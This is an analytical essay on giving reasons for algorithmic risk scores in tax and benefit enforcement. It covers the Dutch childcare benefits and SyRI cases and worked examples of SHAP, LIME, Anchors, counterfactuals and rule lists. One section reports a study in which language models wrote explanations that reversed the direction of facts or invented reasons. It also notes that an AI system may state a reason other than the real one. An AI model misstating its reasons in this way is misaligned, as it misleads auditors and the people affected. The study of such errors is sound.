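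The implications for choosing whom to audit are less clear. Sarid and Ben-Zvi include choosing which factories to inspect among the decisions that need an explanation. Yet they consider a system that suggests people for tax audits unproblematic, as long as its designers can explain its expected effects and possible biases. That is hard to reconcile with their argument that information about the design is not enough.

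The best way to reconcile the two is probably to consider what is at stake. They describe the lack of reasons as a drawback that need not be serious in every case but deserves more weight the bigger the decision. It would then matter much less in an audit of the joinery than in a decision to stop a family's benefit. They also say that greater accuracy and speed may often outweigh this drawback, so they don't rule out acting without grounds. But their argument implies that an authority gives something up when it acts that way, and has to show that it gains enough in return.

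Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about what happens when many offices work like this. The sociologist Max Weber described modern life as "disenchanted", meaning that people believe they could find out how the forces governing them work if they wanted to. That belief would be false under a government that ran on opaque models. They present this as a danger rather than a forecast, and admit that nobody can say how many unexplained decisions it would take to reach that point.

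### What an authority can claim about a person

In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* (2026), Cofone argues that agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although AI sometimes makes this harder. By that standard, an official who tells the joinery's owner that "the system gave you 870" has reported a result without defending the reasoning behind it.

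*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a correct prediction can rest on inadequate grounds. Suppose a model flags the joinery because its owner was born abroad, and the auditor finds four men off the payroll. The case counts as a success in the hit rate, but the owner's birthplace was still a bad reason to suspect him. An authority can also have good grounds to suspect a firm that turns out to be honest.

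The same paper distinguishes between applying evidence to an individual, attributing a personal quality to them, and choosing what to do. For the joinery, the evidence might be that firms with such low wages often underreport them. That may be enough to send an auditor, but it does not show that the owner is dishonest. An official who knows that the score came from the wage bill can see that it is weak evidence about the owner's character, while one who sees only "high risk" may more easily start treating him as a fraudster.

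European Union law already requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions. Fink and Finck, in *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, examine whether that duty still works when those bodies rely on AI. The duty exists so that people can challenge decisions and courts can review them, and a statement that merely repeats a score would help little with either. They conclude that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several things unclear, and that neither the EU's data protection rules nor its AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps. The duty applies to decisions, while much of the dispute about risk scores concerns what officials do before they decide.

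### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands helps parents pay for daycare through a benefit run by its tax authority. About 583,000 households received it in 2020. The authority paid in advance, usually before it had checked a claim, and took money back later if something was wrong. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how this made the system easy to abuse. The authority focused more on fraud after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

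One of its tools was a "risk classification model", which picked out risky applications for staff to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the regulator's report and parliamentary documents, dates the model to 2013. It describes the model as self-learning, meaning that it adjusted as new cases came in. The model's inputs included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The officials who reviewed the selected applications had no details of the information used to produce a score.

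The authority suspended the benefits of the parents the model selected and asked them for more evidence. When the parents asked what was wrong or missing, it often did not answer. The authority could label someone a fraudster and demand large sums back at once over a missing signature on a daycare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share of the fees. Amnesty International reports debts, lost jobs, evictions and divorces. According to Cofone, more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

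The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, used nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and used it to look for organised fraud. The regulator also judged the last two uses discriminatory. Some accounts, including Cofone's, say the model scored dual nationality, but that seems to mix up the first two findings. A parent with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport would count as Dutch on a yes/no question about Dutch citizenship.

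The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for these breaches in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a further fine over a separate list of suspected fraudsters.

### Which harms came from missing reasons

Several things went wrong at once in this case, which people often cite as a warning about opaque models. Better explanations would not have fixed all of these problems.

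The recovery rules would have been just as harsh with a different method of selection. A mother whose file was drawn at random could have faced the same demand over the same missing signature. In 2017 the national ombudsman called the authority's approach disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later concluded that the authority had deliberately sought out and overstepped the limits of enforcement. Amnesty International, which does not argue that the risk model caused all the harm, adds that the fraud work had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave officials a reason to claim back as much as possible.

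The use of nationality was wrong whether or not anyone could see it. A paper checklist with the same question would have discriminated too. Showing officials the reasons might have exposed the problem sooner, since a parent's lawyer who learned of the indicator would surely have objected. But the officials themselves might not have objected. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, so "not a Dutch citizen, check residence" would have looked like a sensible reason, though the regulator found that less intrusive information would have been enough. In some organised fraud cases, staff looked up applicants' nationalities themselves and knowingly used them.

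Missing reasons did cause the other two harms. Reviewing officials could not tell whether a high score reflected a problem with the application or little more than the parent's nationality, so they had no good basis for setting the flag aside. This mattered a great deal because the flag itself triggered the suspension of payments, before anyone had found an error.

The other harm was that parents did not learn what to correct. An official who had found an unsigned contract could have told the mother so without knowing anything about her score. The authority did not give her the justification for the demand, and no technical obstacle prevented it from doing so, although the model is commonly blamed.

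It is also doubtful whether the model was opaque in the strict sense, since investigators could establish that nationality was one of its indicators. The reviewing officials did not get this information. They would have known no more about an interpretable model if their screens had shown only its score.

The dispute over such models continues. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), an article by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes the regulator's doubts about more than 50 algorithms that the Dutch tax authority uses to check returns and for other tasks. The tax authority says it is an exaggeration to call them illegal, because the regulator only questioned whether they comply with the law.

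### What the SyRI court objected to

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on a different Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). The law behind it let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of personal data, including work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts. A risk model then searched the combined data for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. The authorities could file a risk report on anyone the model flagged, which marked that person as worth investigating.

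The court held that this law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion. The court did not object to fighting fraud or to using new technology for it.

The state had kept the risk model and its indicators from the public, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour, and had not shown them to the judges either. The law did not require anyone to tell people that a risk report about them existed, so they had little chance to contest it. The state said the model was fairly simple and did not learn by itself, but the judges could not check this. They also could not check whether the system discriminated, which worried them because the authorities had used it only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The judges found too few limits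 on the amount of data and no adequate independent review before each project.

The judges objected that people outside the system could find out too little about SyRI, and an authority could have met much of that objection by opening the model to independent review. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated or rule that officials must be able to explain each score. The judgment therefore gives stronger support for letting people contest a flag than for requiring the official who handles the flag to understand it.

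The court found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even though it accepted that the report had no direct legal consequences. This finding counts against the idea that a flag is only a lead with no effect of its own.

### Whether humans face the same demand

Experienced auditors sometimes open a file because something about it looks odd, and they can't always say what. Nobody has full access to the brain processes behind a human judgment. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026) describes a "realist" form of this objection, which holds that human adjudication is often opaque too and that people supply its reasons afterwards. If the public accepts this from officials, demanding more of a model may be a double standard.

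Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that the objection confuses causes with reasons. They give the example of a lactose-intolerant woman who refuses cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. Her belief about the milk is her reason, and a brain scan would not make that reason better or worse. Likewise, a taxpayer who asks an auditor to justify a decision wants to know which facts counted against the firm. The auditor can normally name those facts, and the taxpayer can question the answer.

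Officials can lie or be mistaken about their reasons, but courts have ways of dealing with that, whereas they cannot look for bad faith in a model. In 2019, for example, the US Supreme Court refused to accept the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason appeared contrived.

This reply works well against the comparison with brain processes but is weaker against the comparison with an auditor's hunch. Sarid and Ben-Zvi distinguish a hunch from a model's prediction because the tacit knowledge behind a hunch comes from experience of particular times and places, while the prediction comes from general statistics. But this makes little difference to the joinery's owner, who gets no reason in either case. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, add that people tend to come up with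 explanations for their decisions afterwards, whether or not these are true.

The demand for grounds still holds despite this objection, provided the demand also applies to people. Neither an unexplained score nor an unexplained hunch would then be enough to stop a family's benefit. But the objection does show that human judgment is not always open to inspection. The comparison between people and models also leaves out scale. A prejudiced auditor affects the firms in one district, whereas a bad ground built into a national model could affect far more people before anyone noticed.

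### Whether good legal reasons are enough

Slosser and Olsen also disagree with Sarid and Ben-Zvi about what administrative law requires. They think an explanation has to justify the decision but need not reveal what motivated any particular person. An official speaks for an institution, so the test is whether the institution's reasons connect the facts to the law. If those reasons are good, it does not matter that an opaque model helped produce them.

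Austrian law seems to fit this account. In *The Unjustified Denial of a Licence*, Zußner (2026) discusses an invented case in which an authority refuses a licence with the help of software. He concludes that the refusal is unlawful because the authority does not give sufficient reasons, but that the reasons could be sufficient without the applicant knowing the source code.

Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, proposes a way to test whether a machine's reasons are good enough. A human official and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case, with reasons. A senior official, who does not know which is which, bases the final decision on the more convincing draft, and the system then learns from the final version. Slosser limits the idea to routine written decisions with many similar past cases, such as applications for certain benefits. He admits that many human officials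 now give little more than standard phrases. A machine that only has to match them could make that low standard permanent.

This argument is convincing for the final demand for tax, which rests on the four unrecorded workers and not on the score. Here, the view that officials must know the grounds should be limited to the grounds for the decision, which may be unrelated to the grounds for the flag.

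Before the audit, however, the authority has no findings about the joinery. It can offer only a general institutional reason, for example that it audits the firms with the highest scores because 40% of them turn out to have made errors. Slosser and Olsen could call that a justification, while Sarid and Ben-Zvi would call it a second-order reason that is not specific to this firm. It is probably good enough for a short audit, especially since the state may also audit people at random, but it is a much weaker reason to suspend a payment that a family lives on.

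Good reasons for a decision can also hide an unfair choice of whom to investigate. Suppose a model picks a mother because she is not a Dutch citizen, and an official then finds an unsigned contract and refuses the benefit for that reason. The letter to her could be accurate and complete, and a senior official comparing drafts would see nothing wrong with it. Dutch parents with unsigned contracts would keep their money because nobody had looked at their files. The US-based Center for Progressive Reform raises the related problem that an AI system asked to explain its output may give a reason other than the one behind it.

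Slosser and Olsen want institutions that are robust against persuasive but false explanations. For risk scores, that would mean someone inside or outside the authority has to know what the model uses and be able to stop it. That person could be a vetted inspector rather than the auditor who visits the joinery, because the auditor will have their own evidence before the firm owes anything. An official who stops a parent's payments as soon as a flag arrives has no such evidence, so they would have to know the grounds for the flag before acting.

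## The view that an explanation can be supplied alongside an opaque model

Supporters of post hoc explanation think an authority can keep an opaque model even if officials must know the grounds for a flag before they stop a family's payments. A separate program would examine each flagged case and list the facts that raised its score, so the joinery's auditor would see "personnel costs 35% below those of similar firms" next to the score of 870. Unlike Austria's stored rule texts, these explanations would be generated separately for each case.

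If an explanation could be supplied alongside an opaque model, the authority could give reasons without losing accuracy. How useful this would be depends on whether an account of what raised or lowered a score can serve as a reason.

### Who needs which explanation

Germany had 13,525 tax auditors for 7.8 million firms in 2018, according to Mehdiyev, Houy and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Supporting Public Administration Processes*. They audited 2.4% of the firms that year, and only 1.1% of the small ones, yet claimed €13.9 billion in extra tax. With so few audits, choosing better targets is worth a lot of money. Mehdiyev and colleagues expect complex models to choose better than the decision trees in an earlier Austrian study, which people could follow. They did not compare the two, but base their expectation on the nature of tax data, in which fraud is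 rare and the facts interact, and on their experience with other public administration projects.

Mehdiyev and colleagues also describe what different groups need from an explanation. An auditor needs to know why the model picked a particular firm. A manager wants the overall pattern, which a simple model trained to imitate the opaque one can roughly show. Regulators may need both because they are looking for discrimination, and developers need to see into the model itself to find its faults. The audited firms are listed among the interested parties, but none of the four scenarios is for them. Fettke (2023) presented the work two years later in a talk with the same title, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Supporting Public Administration Processes*, and his diagram also included citizens and courts. However, a judge can't determine from a chart of what moved the score whether a tax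 demand is lawful.

Mehdiyev and colleagues ran this early demonstration on partly synthetic data and postponed evaluating it with tax authorities. Some later work has the same weakness. In *Proactive detection of tax fraud using explainable AI techniques*, AlSobeh, Abo El Rob and colleagues (2025) attached an explanation to each flagged return, but their 10,000 returns were synthetic and they had planted the fraud, for example by hiding 20–50% of a taxpayer's income. Such data contain the sort of clue that an explanation can find, while real evaders choose their own methods.

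Those who work most closely on the subject have stayed cautious. *Reviewing the explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) and its importance in tax administration*, a blog article from CIAT, an association of tax administrations, calls the right approach for tax authorities an open question. Fettke's own 2023 guidelines advise developers to try interpretable models first and check whether they really need an opaque one. In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol, the EU's police agency, write that no known method guarantees a full account of how a model works. They still consider these methods the most promising means available.

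### A firm with two warning signs

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a model scores the joinery using two facts: its personnel costs are low for its size, and it shares its address with many other companies. The joinery would score 0.10 if neither were true, 0.30 with only the low personnel costs, and 0.20 with only the shared address. Both are true, and it scores 0.70. The authority flags every firm that scores 0.50 or more.

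Separately, the two signs add 0.20 and 0.10, which would bring the score to only 0.40, so the other 0.30 comes from their combination. Here the four numbers are enough to show this, but a real model may have hundreds of inputs, and nobody could list the score for every combination. Explanation programs therefore feed the model altered versions of the case and record its outputs. Four widely used methods do this in different ways and give four different explanations of the same 0.70.

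### Dividing the score among the facts

SHAP starts from a baseline score and adds the facts about the firm one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score. When facts interact, the result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all the possible orders. With two facts there are only two:

| Order | Low personnel costs add | Crowded address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel costs first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
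| Address first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The averages are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff fairly among the players who earned it together. The averages add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and give the general formula. For fact i, out of n facts, it is

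φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts. f(S) is the model's score given only the facts in S, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those facts come before fact i. Lundberg and Lee show that only these values meet three conditions: the values add up to the score, an absent fact gets nothing, and a fact's value never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes more.

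In practice, the calculation is approximate. The baseline is the average score across many firms, and since most models can't run with a blank input, the program fills the gaps with values from other firms. Twenty facts make more than a million sets, so programs often use only a sample of these sets and assume that the facts vary independently of one another. These shortcuts can make the account of the model inaccurate.

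The auditor sees a bar chart with +0.35 for personnel costs and +0.25 for the address. The chart shows how far each fact moved the score, but not that half of the rise came from the combination of the two. An auditor who subtracts 0.25 from 0.70 would expect the joinery to score 0.45 at a quieter address, but the model would give it 0.30. If the limit for a flag were 0.40 instead of 0.50, that auditor would wrongly conclude that the address made no difference to the flag.

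### Imitating the model near one case

LIME builds a simple imitation of the model that only has to be right in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. The program makes many altered copies of the case by removing some of its facts at random, and gets the model's score for each copy. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. Then it fits a simple formula to the scores, with a cap on how many facts the formula may use. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

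L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near the case, π determines what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

The joinery has only four possible copies. Suppose each removed sign halves a copy's weight. The best-fitting formula then gives 0.40 to low personnel costs and 0.30 to the address, and puts the joinery's score at 0.67 instead of 0.70. If all four copies counted equally, the formula would give them 0.35 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley values. So the bars depend partly on a setting a programmer chose, and the auditor cannot see this from the chart.

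LIME shows which facts raise or lower the prediction in cases like this one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no simple formula that imitates it well. They suggest estimating how closely the formula matches the model and showing the user that estimate, and it seems an authority should do at least this.

The most persuasive example shows LIME exposing a bad model. A program classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, and was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A tax model could similarly rely on which local office had typed in a return, and a test on old cases from the same offices would not reveal this.

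### Finding the facts that are enough

The inventors of LIME later criticised it because users can't tell which other cases the weights hold for. In their replacement, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use if-then rules. An anchor is a rule that holds the model's output almost fixed whatever happens to the rest of the case. For a case x and a rule A, the condition is

E[ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ] ≥ τ

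where z stands for altered copies of the case that still satisfy the rule. In words, at least a share τ of these copies must get the same result as the original. That share is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues require 95%. They also prefer rules with wide coverage, meaning that they apply to many cases.

The program begins with an empty rule and tries adding each fact in turn. It samples altered copies until it identifies the addition that gives the highest precision, keeps that addition, and repeats until the rule's precision passes the limit with high confidence.

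Suppose one firm in ten has a crowded address, one in five has low personnel costs, and the two are unrelated. Under the rule "low personnel costs", only 10% of the altered copies keep the flag, because only 10% also get a crowded address. Under "crowded address", 20% keep it. Under a rule with both conditions, all of them do, so the auditor learns that low personnel costs and a crowded address together are enough for a flag. This rule shows the combination that the Shapley values split in two. Borderline cases may need much longer rules, though, and a rule with nine conditions is hardly easier to use than a chart.

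Anchors can also quickly show a regulator, without a statistician's help, that a model is unfair. For example, in a model trained on the records of released prisoners, Ribeiro and colleagues found a rule that predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property.

### Finding the smallest change that clears the firm

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different result. In the example that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a change, a program searches for an altered case x′ that gets the desired score y′ while staying as close as possible to the real case x. It minimises

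λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the real case. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

Someone has to choose how to measure whether two cases are close. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that fact typically varies between cases, and add up the results. With a cruder measure, their program once returned a negative grade average as the change for a law student. Suppose the typical variation is 5 percentage points for personnel costs as a share of turnover, and 3 for the number of companies at an address. Raising the joinery's personnel costs by 10 points then counts as 2 units, while removing nine other companies from its address counts as 3, so the program would return the change in personnel costs.

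The joinery would score 0.20 without the low personnel costs and 0.30 without the crowded address. Both scores are below the limit of 0.50, so removing either sign clears the firm. The Shapley values make the personnel costs look more important, but the flag depended on both signs. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) traces counterfactual explanations to a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost, and describes a counterfactual as identifying which input caused the system's decision. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the input and running the model again, but there is no equivalent way to check what would have happened if a firm had hired more people.

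### What the auditor can do with each account

| Method | What the joinery's auditor reads | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Personnel costs +0.35, address +0.25 | How far did each fact move the score? |
| LIME | Personnel costs 0.40, address 0.30, with an imperfect fit | Which facts matter in cases like this one? |
| Anchors | Low personnel costs and a crowded address are enough together | Which facts keep the flag in place whatever else changes? |
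| Counterfactual | Without either one of the signs, no flag | What would have had to be different? |

None of these explanations proves that the joinery owes tax. It may have bought a machine that does the work of five people and rented a unit in a business centre where thirty other companies collect their post. Both signs would then be accurate and the score would still be 0.70, but the tax return would be correct.

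But the auditor can tell from each account which records to open. For the personnel costs, these are the payroll, the time sheets, the subcontractors' invoices and the receipts for machinery. For the address, they are the lease, the company register and the workshop's electricity bills.

Counterfactuals can also serve as what Wachter and colleagues call "a guided audit of the data". If the register still lists the joinery at an address it left two years ago, the auditor can see that the flag depended on that entry. With the address corrected, the score is 0.30, so the flag never had a valid basis. An authority with the power to drop cases could drop this one before anyone visits the firm, though Austrian auditors do not have that power.

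These explanations are much weaker evidence that a model is fair. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from data with a known racial bias. The changes that would have given black students an average score included a change of race, but the changes for white students did not. A white student who read only their own explanation would have seen no sign that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are likely to be the best tool for finding systematic bias, and statistics on millions of tax returns revealed the racial gap in US audits.

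### Counterfactuals in customs work

Researchers at the University of Antwerp have applied these methods to Belgian customs. In *Explainable Techniques to Contribute to a more Fair and Transparent Tax AI*, Brughmans gives the example of a declaration for bananas from Colombia that a model predicts is fraudulent. The model would predict that the declaration was compliant if the goods were avocados from the USA.

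*NICE* (2021), by Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, is one algorithm for finding such changes. It finds the most similar known case with the other outcome, here a shipment that the model would clear, and copies that shipment's values into the flagged declaration until the prediction changes. Each value comes from a real case, so the algorithm cannot suggest an impossible value such as a negative grade average.

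The banana example is correct about the model but rather unhelpful to a customs officer. The officer learns that the goods and their origin mattered, and could examine the certificate of origin or open the container, but gets no idea of what might be wrong. Another Antwerp presentation, *Counterfactual explanations*, has a better example. A load of Belgian wood, declared at 2,000 kg and €15,000, would get a different result at 1,900 kg and €16,000. The price per kilo would then be about €8.42 instead of €7.50, which suggests that the importer may have understated the value to save duty. This is a familiar way of cheating, and the officer can check for it by weighing the load and asking for the invoice.

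Brughmans also lists the explanations each group gets. Targeting officers, who choose the shipments to inspect, get high-level explanations that should shorten their investigations. Domain experts get aggregated ones, from which they may learn something new about fraud, and data scientists use explanations to improve the model. The entry for the importer is "No explanations". Wachter and colleagues would give counterfactuals to everyone affected, so that people can contest a decision or change their situation. That makes sense for a loan, because an applicant has to earn more money to use the advice, whereas an importer could simply type a different weight. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, thinks counterfactuals might suit what the EU's Court of Justice asked for in a 2025 ruling, but she is writing about credit scoring.

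Choosing which explanation to give also creates what Brughmans calls a moral hazard. The joinery has two valid counterfactuals, and a real case may have dozens. In a study of more than 192,000 explanations, Brughmans and Melis found that different methods gave different explanations so often that a dishonest user could include or leave out a chosen fact. If changing either a mother's citizenship or her unsigned daycare contract would clear her, the authority could truthfully show the reviewing official only the contract. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* warns that outside auditors can find this hard to detect even with full access to the procedure. An authority could reduce the danger by choosing a method in advance and showing officials every change that would by itself clear the case, including those that would embarrass the authority.

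### Reasons that a language model writes

Few auditors, and even fewer taxpayers, want to read a bar chart of Shapley values, so researchers have begun to use language models to explain the values in ordinary sentences. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often such explanations are wrong. They trained models on four datasets about loans, jobs and education, and selected 100 people from each who had received a bad result. They then gave five language models each person's details and the three facts with the largest SHAP values, and had them write the person an explanation.

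The researchers then compared each text with the SHAP values behind it. They checked whether it gave the person's details correctly, whether it correctly said if each of the three facts helped or hurt, and whether it put those facts in the right order.

| Language model | Details correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
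| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

A wrong direction is the most serious error for an auditor, because it turns a point in the firm's favour into a suspicion. At the best rate in the table, 1,000 explanations with three facts each would contain about 42 wrong directions, spread over at least 14 explanations. With GPT-4o mini, there would be about 864, spread over at least 288. Accuracy rose with the price of the model, and none of the five is among the strongest models available now, so an authority could probably improve on that best rate. But an authority that keeps tax data on its own computers may have to use a small model, and the small models in the table did badly.

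Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common error a "plausible falsehood". In 86% of the cases where the text got the direction of a fact's effect wrong, it presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result. In the data on Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because people would expect more experience to be better. Two other models generated explanations that cited past difficulties for students who had never failed a class. When the top three facts all favoured a student, none of them could explain the bad result, so the model made up a reason.

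Errors of this kind are hard to catch because they sound sensible. Suppose the joinery's long trading history lowered its score, but the text lists the history as a reason for suspicion. The auditor spends a day on old accounts and has no reason to check the SHAP values.

In the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini also got the direction of the most important fact right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The errors were triggered by having one to five years' experience, which was more common among women, so hiding a person's sex from the language model doesn't fix the gap. The two most accurate models showed no such gaps.

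Another model can do some of the checking. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model writes the text and a second extracts the order, direction and value of each fact, which the system compares with the SHAP values. The first model then revises the text using a list of the errors. This process catches sentences that contradict the chart, but not a chart that misdescribes the model or a register entry that is out of date.

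For a tax office, a fixed sentence with blanks would often be safer than an explanation written by a language model. An example is "Personnel costs are [35]% below those of similar firms, which raised the score by [0.35]." If a program fills in the blanks correctly, the sentence can't get the direction of the effect wrong. The language model adds a story that links the facts, which the SHAP values don't contain. It bases those links on its general estimate of what is likely, which is also the source of its plausible falsehoods.

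### How a pointer becomes a hypothesis

Critics object that a list of influential data is not a reason. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's distinction between causes and reasons applies here too. A Shapley value describes what caused a number to be high, but a taxpayer who asks why the authority suspects her wants a reason. Wachter and colleagues concede the main point when they write that a counterfactual describes only what the system believes, "which need not reflect reality". They mention someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. A perfectly accurate explanation of that belief would name the star sign, which is no reason to trust anybody.

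The objection is correct about what these methods produce, but the output can still be useful to someone who knows the trade. "Personnel costs 35% below those of similar firms" is a fact about the joinery, and an auditor can think of several possible causes. The firm may pay some workers in cash, it may have bought a machine, or it may use subcontractors and book their invoices elsewhere. The auditor supplies these possibilities from experience, since the explanation contains none of them, and each would leave different evidence in the records. A new machine would leave an invoice and an entry in the list of assets, and subcontractors would leave bills and bank transfers.

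Suppose the auditor finds no machine and no subcontractors. Customers paid for 13,600 hours of work in the year, but the payroll covers only 6,800. Four people working 1,700 hours each would account for the difference. The auditor now has a reason to think the joinery has four unrecorded workers, and that reason does not rely on the Shapley value. The owner can respond to it, perhaps by showing that his two sons and their wives helped out unpaid.

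Mehdiyev and colleagues describe the auditor's purpose in reading these explanations as "justification". That word is too strong, because the 6,800 hours, rather than the explanations, justify a tax demand.

### When the pointer leads nowhere

For some scores, such as an anomaly score, which measures how much a firm differs from other firms, an auditor can't get from the explanation to a hypothesis at all. The model may have been trained without any audit results. A firm can be unusual because it hides income, because it is in a rare trade such as making church organs, or because it pays more tax than it needs to. Many facts may also each contribute a little to the score. If 60 facts each add 0.01, the three at the top of the explanation chart account for only 5% of the rise. The chart looks the same as one with three good leads, unless it also shows how much of the rise it leaves out.

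Explanations based on network features are also hard to use. A model may score the joinery on its connections, such as a supplier that shares a director with a company that vanished owing VAT. If the explanation names the director and the company, the auditor has something to look up, as with the Austrian rule about the Eurofisc watchlist. But the evidence is in other firms' files, which the owner may never have seen and tax secrecy may prevent the auditor from showing him. Many network models also compress the connections into unnamed columns of numbers, and an explanation such as "component 17: +0.30" gives the auditor nothing to check.

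An explanation program also cannot find a pattern if it varies the wrong things. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". A program that hides one patch of the picture at a time can't reveal this, since the brown tint is in every patch. Similarly, a program that only alters entries in the joinery's own return will miss a pattern in who trades with whom.

Missing data can make explanations misleading. AlSobeh and colleagues point out that gaps in tax data are often informative, so they gave their model extra inputs that record whether an entry is missing. An auditor might then read that an empty field for wage costs added 0.20 to the joinery's score. The owner may have left it blank to hide something, but the firm may also be too new to have a figure, or the tax office may have lost a page when it scanned the return. The auditor should check the tax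 office's own files before asking the owner anything.

AlSobeh and colleagues also filled in missing financial figures with estimates from related data. If a tax authority did this, the explanation could cite low wage costs that the joinery never declared, and the auditor would look for workers to explain a figure that the authority's own software had estimated. To prevent this, the software has to mark every estimated figure before the auditor sees it.

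## The view that enforcement should use only interpretable models

An authority that pairs an opaque model with an explanation program has two systems to check, and the explanation can be wrong even when the score is right. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a model should be simple enough to read if its output can seriously harm people, which would remove the need for an explanation program. The joinery's auditor would then see the calculation behind the score instead of another program's account of it.

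Her case depends on the claims that explanations of opaque models are unreliable and that interpretable models usually predict about as well. If interpretable models predicted much worse, an authority would have to choose between catching more evaders and being able to say why it picked someone.

If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, the authority could use the explanation instead of the model. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it in some cases. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the auditor can't tell which cases those are.

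This argument is strongest against programs that build a simpler copy of the model, as LIME does around a single case. It is weaker against counterfactuals. The statement that a case would not have been flagged without the crowded address covers only one change, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it. The statement is correct but leaves a lot out. Rudin objects separately to explanations that leave out too much. In one of her examples, a map of the parts of a photo that a network relied on looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

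An explanation can also reproduce a model's scores well but misstate how the model reached them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a formula that imitated its scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a formula containing race could imitate a tool that uses only those two factors.

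### Models that a person can read

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. An invented list for tax audits might read:

- If personnel costs are more than 30% below those of similar firms and more than 13 companies share the address, flag the firm.
- Otherwise, if someone at the firm has links to a company on a fraud watchlist, flag the firm.
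- Otherwise, do not flag it.

The joinery meets the first condition, and that condition is the whole reason for its flag. Nobody has to write such a list by hand. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, searches past cases for the list with the lowest total of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 past audits, another rule has to correct at least 100 mistakes to be worth adding. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can eliminate most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for a Florida crime dataset in under a minute.

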